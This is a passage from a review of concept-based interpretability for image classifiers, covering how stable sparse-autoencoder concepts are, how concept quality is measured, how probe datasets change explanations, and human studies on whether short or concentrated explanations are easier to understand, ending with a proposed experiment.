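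This criticism weakens the claim that another run would find the same DINOv2 concepts, but it does not affect the masking test for "Elsewhere" concepts, which shows how a given direction responds to changes in the image.

*FaCT* instead varied how many dictionary entries could be active at once, using 8, 16 and 32. Agreement between the resulting dictionaries was 0.76 at an early layer of a DenseNet-121 and 0.70 at the last block. Most concepts therefore seem to have a fairly close counterpart when this setting changes, but these figures are averages, so a minority may have none.

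### Unstable concepts in a stable subspace

A concept that does not recur when an SAE is retrained may still describe something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 concepts, that differed only in their random seed. They counted a concept as recurring in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the concepts recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% recurred in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the 10% figure only to about 8%.

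The unstable concepts differed from run to run but spanned similar subspaces. In the bicycle example, one run might find the wheel directions $f$ and $r$, and another might find $f + r$ and $f - r$, which span the same plane.

The team reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The team doesn't claim that every unstable concept in a real model arises this way.

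As with MCD's subspaces, the plane's total contribution in the penultimate layer stays the same whichever directions describe it, but the individual shares change. Twenty unstable concepts in the tail of a profile, at 1.5% each, might therefore have arbitrary individual shares but a meaningful joint share of 30%, so it would be safer to report them as one group.

### Random baselines and the C²-score

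People can find a pattern in almost any set of pictures, so testing whether concepts are meaningful requires a meaningless baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues fitted the same sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a trained GPT-2 language model and to one with random weights. They found many stable concepts in the trained model but few in the random one. Automatic descriptions of the random model's concepts could still score well, so a plausible description is weak evidence that a concept reflects something the network has learned.

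The C²-score from *FaCT* tests whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. For concept $k$ and image $I$, an attribution map shows which pixels activated the concept. The method uses the map to average DINOv2's features over those pixels, which gives a vector $E^k(I)$. The consistency of the concept is

$$\sum_{I \neq J} S^{k,I}\, S^{k,J} \cos\big(E^k(I),\, E^k(J)\big)$$

where $S^{k,I}$ is the concept's activation on image $I$, scaled to sum to one over the images. The C²-score is the average consistency of the concepts minus that of an imaginary concept with a random map on every image.

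Subtracting the random concept's consistency makes a large difference for concepts from a single class. The random concept's consistency is 0.0005 over all of ImageNet but averages 0.40 within a class, because photographs of the same kind of object resemble one another in every part of the image. A raw consistency of 0.45 would therefore be excellent for a concept shared by all classes but barely better than chance for one from a dictionary built for a single class, such as CRAFT's.

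*FaCT* reports an average C²-score of 0.37 for its concepts, compared with 0.09 for the individual channels of the same kind of network. In a study with 38 participants, every participant's interpretability ratings of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 participants.

A low C²-score still doesn't prove that a concept is an artefact. A genuine positional concept would probably score close to the random baseline, because the left side of one photograph may show a tree and the left side of another a wall. An "Elsewhere" concept might also score low, because the surroundings of rabbits vary. The evaluation also left out concepts that fire on fewer than five images, and some of these may be rare but decisive.

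Other measures of concept quality have similar limitations, and they often disagree. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared seven measures across 27 combinations of SAE design, vision model and image collection. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign to what theory predicts.

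One of the seven was a score based on a language model. The model is given captions of image patches, infers what activates a concept and predicts where else the concept will be active. Its scores correlated at 0.62 with those of people who did a similar task, but the comparison used only 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. None of the measures based on the dictionary's structure was a good substitute for this score, so a concept that passes one test may well fail another.

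### Removing the concept from the photograph

Deleting a concept's coefficient shows what the later layers do with the concept, but not whether its label is right. Changing the photograph can test the label. If the "grass" concept responds to grass, replacing the grass with sand should lower its coefficient. If the classifier also uses grass, the class probability should fall.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to remove concepts from photographs, such as grass, roundness or plastic from pictures of golf balls. They asked the generator to keep everything else as similar as possible. They measured importance with Visual-TCAV, a version of TCAV that accounts for the size of a concept's effect as well as its sign.

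Across 41 concepts and four networks, the more a concept's importance fell, the more its removal tended to lower the class probability (rank correlation 0.66). This supports the importance scores, though an edit that damages the whole object would also lower both importance and class probability. Making the same kind of edit in an unrelated part of the image would help rule that out.

The researchers paired each concept with a class for which it seemed relevant, such as stripes with zebras. The test therefore provides little evidence about the low-importance concepts in an ordinary profile, where a concept with a 1.5% share might change the probability by less than the editing errors do.

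### Different example images, different concepts

Even a reproducible concept can depend on the images researchers used to find it. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same ResNet18 scene classifier using two probe datasets (collections of labelled images), ADE20k and Pascal. The explanation for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when they used ADE20k, but consisted of a plaything and a road when they used Pascal.

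The network was identical in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the explanation. This is partly because an explanation can only use objects that people have labelled in the image collection. How often each object appears also matters. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, and the Pascal explanation for "corn field" gave weight to dogs.

The regression behind these explanations relies only on correlations, so it is especially sensitive to such differences. But two other methods had similar problems. One, NetDissect, names individual neurons after the labelled objects that activate them. It gave very different names to 60 of 123 neurons when the image collection changed. One neuron was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

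Ramaswamy and colleagues also computed TCAV directions for 32 concepts that both collections contain. The directions detected their concepts well, but the two directions for the same concept were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.078. The same concept could therefore matter a great deal with one collection and hardly at all with the other. The team recommends using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data.

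Using generated pictures of a concept instead of real photographs can also change its direction. Astolfi and colleagues made pictures of their 41 concepts with three image generators and compared the resulting directions with those from real photographs. The similarity averaged between 0.54 and 0.59, and ranged from 0.16–0.31 for cast iron to 0.71–0.87 for a honeycombed texture. The generated pictures of a concept were also more alike than the real ones, so they probably left out some of the ways it can appear.

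Replacing real example pictures of a concept with generated ones changed the concept's importance score by about 0.04 on average, ignoring the sign. When Astolfi and colleagues used real example pictures, editing the concept out of the class photographs lowered its score by 0.03 on average. Switching the type of example picture therefore affected the score about as much as removing the concept from the photographs. A change of that size could determine whether a concept near the bottom of the ranking appears in the explanation.

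CRAFT and similar methods avoid part of this problem because they need no labelled examples, but their results still depend on which photographs of the class are used. Repeating the extraction on photographs from another source would show which small concepts appear again.

### Whether unreliable concepts are the unimportant ones

If low-importance concepts are mostly artefacts, they should fail these tests more often than important ones. The closest evidence comes from language models. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable and unstable concepts from their SAEs and compared the effects. Unstable concepts fired in 0.18% of positions and stable ones in 0.44%, so the team removed four unstable concepts for every stable one. Removing the unstable concepts still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

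Unstable concepts therefore tend to be unimportant, but they are a minority of the unimportant concepts. About 10% of the dictionary was unstable, or some 1,600 of 16,384 concepts. Even if all of them fell in the less important half, they would make up only a fifth of it, and the rest would be concepts that recurred at least some of the time.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) gives a weaker hint from a model that handles both images and text. The ten concepts it highlights had an average similarity of 0.98 between two runs with different seeds, compared with 0.93 for the whole dictionary. But nearly every concept kept the same position in the list in both runs, which suggests that the runs started from a common dictionary, in which case Brzozowski and Chung's objection would apply. The ten concepts were also chosen for their role in spatial tasks, not for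 their importance to a class.

No published study of image classifiers seems to have sorted concepts by their importance to a class and then tested whether the less important ones are less real. Choi and colleagues measured the stability of individual concepts but did not relate it to class importance. The C²-score results average over concepts of all sizes. Whether the tail consists of artefacts or of real but weak evidence is therefore untested.

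FaCT already provides both a contribution and a consistency value for each concept, so plotting one against the other would be a start. A fuller study would train several dictionaries from different random starts, group the concepts by their share of a class's logit, and report how many in each group recur across dictionaries. It would also have to compare concepts that fire equally often, since rare concepts have low average importance and could be unstable simply because they provide fewer examples to learn from. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, most SAEs recovered the true concepts less well when some concepts were much rarer than others.

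## Whether people understand concentrated explanations better

Researchers often leave low-importance concepts out of a chart to make it easier to understand, whether or not those concepts are real. The reasoning is that people can keep only a few items in mind at once, and a chart of a few concepts leaves out little when those concepts hold most of the importance. By this reasoning, people should understand a concentrated explanation better than a diffuse one. Some researchers already assume this. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) used the Gini index to measure how concentrated heatmaps were and described concentrated ones as more human-friendly, but did not test this on people.

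### What counts as one item

The first step usually relies on Miller's rule that working memory holds seven items, give or take two. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper about explaining models of tabular data through typical examples, applies the rule to explanations and warns that too many examples overload a lay reader. It also calls for experiments to find the corresponding limit for tabular explanations.

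The rule applies less directly to charts, because a reader can look back at the chart instead of holding a list of 15 concepts in memory. The limit matters more when the reader has to combine the concepts or remember them while looking at a new photograph.

People can also group several things into one item. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, without being told its rule, and predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. People predicted well if the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it as they would, even if the algorithm was a large language model. Otherwise, they did little better than chance, even for an algorithm that just counted certain words.

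A reader might similarly take in wheels, frame, handlebar and saddle as one item, "bicycle parts". A profile spread over those four concepts could then be easier to use than one concentrated on a single unfamiliar texture. This is only a suggestion, because the experiment involved neither images nor explanations. But it is a good reason not to assume that more concepts take more effort to understand.

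### A short list can hide a diffuse profile

Suppose two classes each have 25 concepts. In the first, each of the top five holds 18% of the importance, and the other twenty share the remaining 10%. In the second, every concept holds 4%. A chart of the top five concepts has five bars for either class, but it omits 10% of the importance in the first and 80% in the second. Removing those five concepts would lower the second class's logit by only a fifth, though a reader who sees only the chart might expect the logit to collapse.

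Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, measured how much a short list of features can leave out. The final layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 can use all 2,048 numbers in the activation, or features, for every class. They trained a sparse replacement that used only 20 to 30 features per class. They then tested both layers with only the ten highest-weighted features for each class, and again with only the remaining features. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet.

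| Classifier | All features | Top ten only | All but the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary final layer | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse final layer | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained network | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Sparse, adversarially trained network | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

Cutting the list to ten features lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for the sparse layer and 15.5 points for the ordinary layer. The gap was wider for a language model that classified film reviews. The ordinary layer scored 53% with only its top five features, barely better than guessing, and 91% with all the features except those five. The sparse layer scored 90% with only its top five. A reader would thus have learned almost nothing about how the ordinary layer worked from a list of its five highest-weighted features.

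Wong and colleagues ranked the features by weight, and ranking them by contribution might have preserved more accuracy. Still, the results support the second step of the argument when a profile really is concentrated. A short chart alone doesn't show that a profile is concentrated, but a curve of SURF error against the number of concepts could show how far a list can be cut.

### How many concepts people recognise

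The most direct evidence on explanation length comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues, who recruited 125 people online and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth saw ten example images per class. Each participant worked through ten photographs. For each one, those in the concept groups marked every concept as present or absent while the screen updated the scores of four candidate classes, then chose the class they thought the model had predicted.

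| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

People recognised a smaller share of the concepts when there were more, but they identified the model's prediction almost equally often. The standard deviations in the last column were between 22 and 30 points, far larger than the differences between groups.

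The drop in recognition may not come from limited memory, because participants could judge each concept separately, without remembering the others. They also spent less time on each concept, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight, so haste or boredom may explain part of the drop. Participants didn't have to combine the concepts themselves. For the concept groups, class scores were calculated from the participants' marks, and the last column gives how often the highest-scoring class matched the model's prediction. The experiment therefore tested how well people find concepts in a photograph, but hardly tested whether they understand how the concepts add up.

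In a second part, participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts agreed with the model, and chose the one they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32 concepts, but many participants were weighing simplicity against correctness and might have chosen differently if the trade-off had been different.

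Later work treats these numbers as more certain than they are. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites 32 as a strict upper bound and eight as the most accurate length, and presents it as a strength that most of its explanations have eight concepts or fewer. Accuracy was 1.2 points higher with eight concepts than with 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

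Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the number of concepts, not the spread of importance, but their recognition rates allow an estimate of how the best explanation length might depend on that spread. This estimate assumes that a photograph contains all 32 concepts of a class and that people miss important and unimportant concepts equally often. Multiplying the share of importance on the chart by the recognition rate then gives the share held by the concepts the reader recognizes. In the concentrated profile below, the first eight concepts hold 90% of the importance, the next eight 6% and the last sixteen 4%.

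| Concepts shown | Even profile | Concentrated profile |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18% | 65% |
| 16 | 31% | 59% |
| 32 | 57% | 57% |

The short list is the best choice for the concentrated profile and by far the worst for the even one. If the estimate is roughly right, no single limit such as 16 or 32 suits every class. With all 32 concepts on the chart, the two profiles give equal results, because the calculation counts only one benefit of concentration, which is that it allows a shorter list. The calculation does not address whether concentration also helps people who see the full list.

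### Recognising a concept and knowing how it counts

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, distinguish understanding the elements of a decision from understanding the computation that uses them. For example, someone could recognise foam, coffee, a cup handle and a saucer perfectly without knowing how they combine to produce the espresso logit. Like most studies with people, theirs tests understanding of the elements.

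In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared individual neurons with CRAFT concepts. They recruited 481 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of 392. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or concept, nine contrasting images, and two new images. The participant then chose the new image that shared the pattern of the first nine, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

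| Experiment | Network | Neurons | CRAFT concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, people could sometimes answer without seeing the pattern. If the nine strongly activating images showed various things and the contrasting ones all showed monkeys, people could answer just by ruling out the monkey. For the other two experiments, the team chose contrasting images from similar categories, though they concede that this only partly solved the problem.

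They also checked that the concepts mattered to the network about as much as the neurons they replaced. The two were equally important in ResNet50, and the concepts were slightly more important in VGG16, so it is unlikely that people did better with concepts simply because the concepts were more important. But participants saw one neuron or concept at a time and weren't shown its importance, so the experiments varied the kind of unit but not how importance was spread across units.

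One of their measurements concerns how each concept is spread across neurons, rather than how importance is spread across concepts. People understood ResNet50's concepts better than VGG16's (85.1% against 81.5%), even though ResNet50's were spread over more neurons. A concept can therefore involve many neurons and still be clear to a person.

*FaCT* reports a study in which 38 volunteers rated, on a five-point scale, how easily they could find a meaning in the top ten images for a concept or channel. The researchers sampled 200 of their concepts and 60 channels from a comparable network, half of each from early layers and half from late ones. The volunteers rated the concepts far higher than the channels. Each volunteer saw some concepts with maps of the pixels that had activated them and others without, and the researchers compared each concept's ratings with and without the maps. The maps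 raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average, and of one concept for upward-facing curves by 2.5 points. *FaCT* plots this comparison for concepts that scored 2.5 or less without the maps. Concepts picked for their low scores tend to score higher on any second rating, so some of the increase may be chance. The volunteers saw concepts one at a time here too, and the study varied only the kind of unit and how it was displayed.

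Colin, Oliver and Serre replaced ratings with a harder task. Participants studied a concept through a synthetic image, nine photographs and their heatmaps, and then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the concept to appear. The score depends on how the clicked point ranks among all points of the concept's heatmap. If $p$ is that rank, as a fraction, and $p_\mu$ is the rank of the map's average value, a click above the average scores

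$$0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}$$

A click on an average point scores 0.5. If the average lies at the 60th percentile, a click at the 90th scores 0.875.

With 119 participants, the median score was 71% for DINOv2, 78% for its successor DINOv3, and 87% for a version of DINOv2 trained to match human judgments of similarity. That version was 7 points less accurate on ImageNet. The same three researchers extended the test to six networks and 228 participants in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* Scores were highest for a network trained on labelled images, at 86%, and ranged from 71% to 80% for the general-purpose networks.

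Both experiments used only the three most important concepts in each photograph. They varied the network, which probably also changed the kind of concept. Nobody measured how much of the importance those three concepts held, so two networks could receive the same score even if one relies on three concepts and the other on a hundred. The results also don't cover concepts ranked below the top three.

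In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants described each recognisable concept in one or two words. The study then measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same concept were, and how similar the descriptions of different concepts in the same class were. Ideally, the first similarity is high and the second is low. A class with five near-identical beer concepts would do badly on the second measure, even if each concept was clear. This measure would help to identify profiles in which importance is diffuse only because the dictionary contains near-duplicates, though the study did not vary the spread of importance.

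### Predicting a classifier from five features

An older experiment by Wong and colleagues, using their ordinary and sparse final layers, comes closest to testing concentration. Participants saw five features that one of the layers used for an unnamed class, each with its weight, and chose which of three photographs the classifier would assign to that class with the highest probability. Over 1,000 tasks for each layer, they chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

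Both groups saw five features, so the length of the explanation cannot account for the difference. Those five were a sizeable share of the features the class depended on in the sparse layer, but in the ordinary layer they were five out of as many as 2,048. This is good evidence that a short list works better when it comes from a classifier that uses few features.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people find concentration itself easier to understand, because it changed the features and the classifier as well as the spread of the weights. The sparse layer's features seem to have been clearer than the other layer's. For the class "quill", they included a feathery texture and a glass bottle. If the sparse layer tends to select recognisable features, people would do better with it even if its weights were evenly spread.

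Replacing the final layer also changes the model being explained. Wong and colleagues examined a language model that other researchers had trained not to treat mentions of identity groups as signs of toxic comments. By looking at the model's features after giving it a sparse final layer, they found that it counted such words as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to a toxic comment could lower its score from 0.52 to 0.49, enough to flip the prediction. The short explanation helped them find this behavior, but they confirmed it on the model with the sparse layer, and the original model might behave differently.

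### When more concepts are better

Any short list of concepts misdescribes a classifier that adds up many weak signs, even if each item is clear. For the class with 25 equal concepts, the accurate explanation is that no small group of concepts determines the classification. Someone may need to know this before relying on the classifier when part of an object is hidden.

Many clear concepts may also be easier to understand than a few mixed ones. The comparison with neurons supports this, since people did worse with neurons, which tend to mix unrelated patterns, even though the neurons were about as important. Splitting a mixed concept makes each part clearer and spreads importance across more concepts, as happened with CRAFT's sub-concepts.

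Suwal and colleagues found that simplifying a network can have the opposite effect. They removed up to 70% of the weights of a ResNet-18 and retrained it, with almost no loss of accuracy. Light pruning made the heatmaps more concentrated and left the CRAFT concepts for "parachute" coherent, but it did not concentrate the concept profile. After 20% pruning, the score of the leading concept fell from about 0.50 to 0.37. From 30% pruning onwards, the concepts increasingly mixed canopies with water, folds of cloth and unrelated textures. The researchers judged the coherence of the concepts by eye and for only one class, so the result is mainly illustrative.

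Work on concept bottleneck models also suggests that using few concepts is not enough on its own. Panousis and Marcos found that their clarity measure, which combines sparsity, precision and accuracy, matched people's trust in a model's explanations better than any of the three did alone. People did not seem to judge explanations only by how few concepts they used, though they may trust an explanation they don't understand.

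A complete explanation also fails if people can't follow it. Participants with 32 concepts missed 43% of those present, so readers of a long list may overlook concepts that a short list would omit. But simplifying an explanation can make it match the classifier less closely. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained a scene classifier with 16 concepts, a number they chose because of the earlier human study. For detailed scene classes, the explanation's average distance from the classifier's outputs was 4.12 when it could use only the presence or absence of each concept, compared with 2.20 when it could use continuous values. The researchers assumed that yes-or-no concepts are easier to understand but did not test this.

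A chart could be easy to read and still account for every concept if it showed the largest concepts separately and the rest in a few named groups. Each group would have its total share, and readers could expand it to see its concepts. One bar labelled "Background, 30%" is much easier to take in than twenty bars of 1.5%. This works only if the groups make sense to people and their totals are meaningful, and nobody seems to have tested it for image classifiers.

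### Ratings by language models

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers have begun to automate them. For *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) first collected 2,700 judgments from people, mostly students, comparing explanations from three concept bottleneck models. Three people judged each of 900 pairs, either choosing the more useful explanation or calling the two equally good or equally bad. All three agreed on only 31% of the pairs, and 12% had no majority.

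The team then had five multimodal language models score each explanation from 1 to 9 and added up the scores. The totals matched 71% of clear human preferences and 83% of unanimous ones, compared with 50% for guessing. When the team asked the models to compare two explanations directly, swapping their order changed the answer in 17% to 33% of cases. Scoring each explanation separately avoids this problem.

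These ratings can't show whether people prefer concentrated explanations, because both the people and the language models saw only the top five concepts, with contributions rescaled to sum to one. The charts therefore don't show how much importance lies outside the top five. The two classes with 25 concepts would produce identical charts, with five bars of 20% each, although the top five concepts hold 90% of the importance in one class and 20% in the other. The charts do show how the top five compare with one another, and they omit any concept below 1% after rescaling, so a very concentrated explanation may have only one or two bars.

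The instructions to the language models may also introduce bias. The models are told to judge whether the concepts cover complementary aspects of the class, which could count against an accurate explanation of a class that depends on one concept. They are also told to judge whether the weights are plausible, but they see only the photograph and the chart, so they cannot check whether the classifier uses those concepts. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that a high rank does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

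To make the benchmark informative about spread, the team could leave the contributions unscaled, add a sixth bar for all other concepts, and collect new judgments on the same photographs. If the preferences stay the same, the hidden share probably makes little difference to how people judge an explanation.

### An experiment that would isolate concentration

To isolate the effect of concentration, an experiment has to vary the distribution of importance while keeping the concepts, photographs and explanation length the same. Natural classes differ in all of these, so it would be easier to build small artificial classifiers and choose their weights.

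An experiment could compare two classifiers that use the same ten concepts, all of which people recognise about equally well. The first classifier gives a photograph 77.5 points for one concept and 2.5 points for each of the other nine, while the second gives 10 points for each. The effective number of concepts is 2.8 for the first classifier and 10 for the second. Participants would study the weights and then predict which of two new photographs receives more points.

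Suppose photograph A contains the heavy concept and one other, and photograph B contains the remaining eight.

| Classifier | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 80 | 20 |
| Even | 20 | 80 |

Both margins are 60 points, but the right answer is different, so nobody could do well with both classifiers by guessing from the photographs alone. Other pairs should have the same answer under both classifiers, to catch people who only count concepts. The heavy concept should also differ between participants, in case one of the ten concepts is unusually easy to spot.

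Participants would see one of three charts: all ten concepts, the top three with a bar for the rest, or the top three rescaled to sum to one. The top three hold 82.5% of the points in the concentrated classifier and 30% in the even one. If people predict the concentrated classifier better even when they see all ten concepts, concentration itself helps. If they do better only with the shorter charts, concentration helps because it allows a short list. Comparing the two shorter charts would show whether the bar for the rest is enough to make people realize the list is incomplete.

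In half of the trials, the researchers could label each photograph with the concepts it contains. Mistakes in those trials would come from combining the concepts, not from failing to find them. To test the memory argument, the researchers could also hide the chart before some of the predictions.

*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) offers a good model for the procedure. Participants first learned from explained examples, such as why a cactus grows slowly, and then classified new ones. One group saw full explanations, while the others saw explanations with irrelevant details removed, with irrelevant details clustered, or with both changes. In a concept-based explanation, clustering would mean replacing the small bars with a few named groups.

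The experiment should score people's predictions rather than ask them how well they understood. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), laypeople who received no explanation rated their understanding of the system's reasoning at 0.74 on average, as high as in some groups that had concepts and could correct them.

Pairing each of the two classifiers with each of the three charts gives six groups of participants. If prediction accuracy varies between people about as much as it did in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, where the standard deviation was around 24 points, each group would need about 90 people for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. The six groups would need about 540 people in total, not many more than Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited.

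Another group could test the effect of diffuseness that comes from the dictionary. The researchers would keep the concentrated classifier but split its heavy concept into five narrower ones worth 15.5 points each. They would use photographs in which the five always appear together, so every photograph would receive the same score as before. If people then predicted the scores less accurately, the finer dictionary would be the cause.
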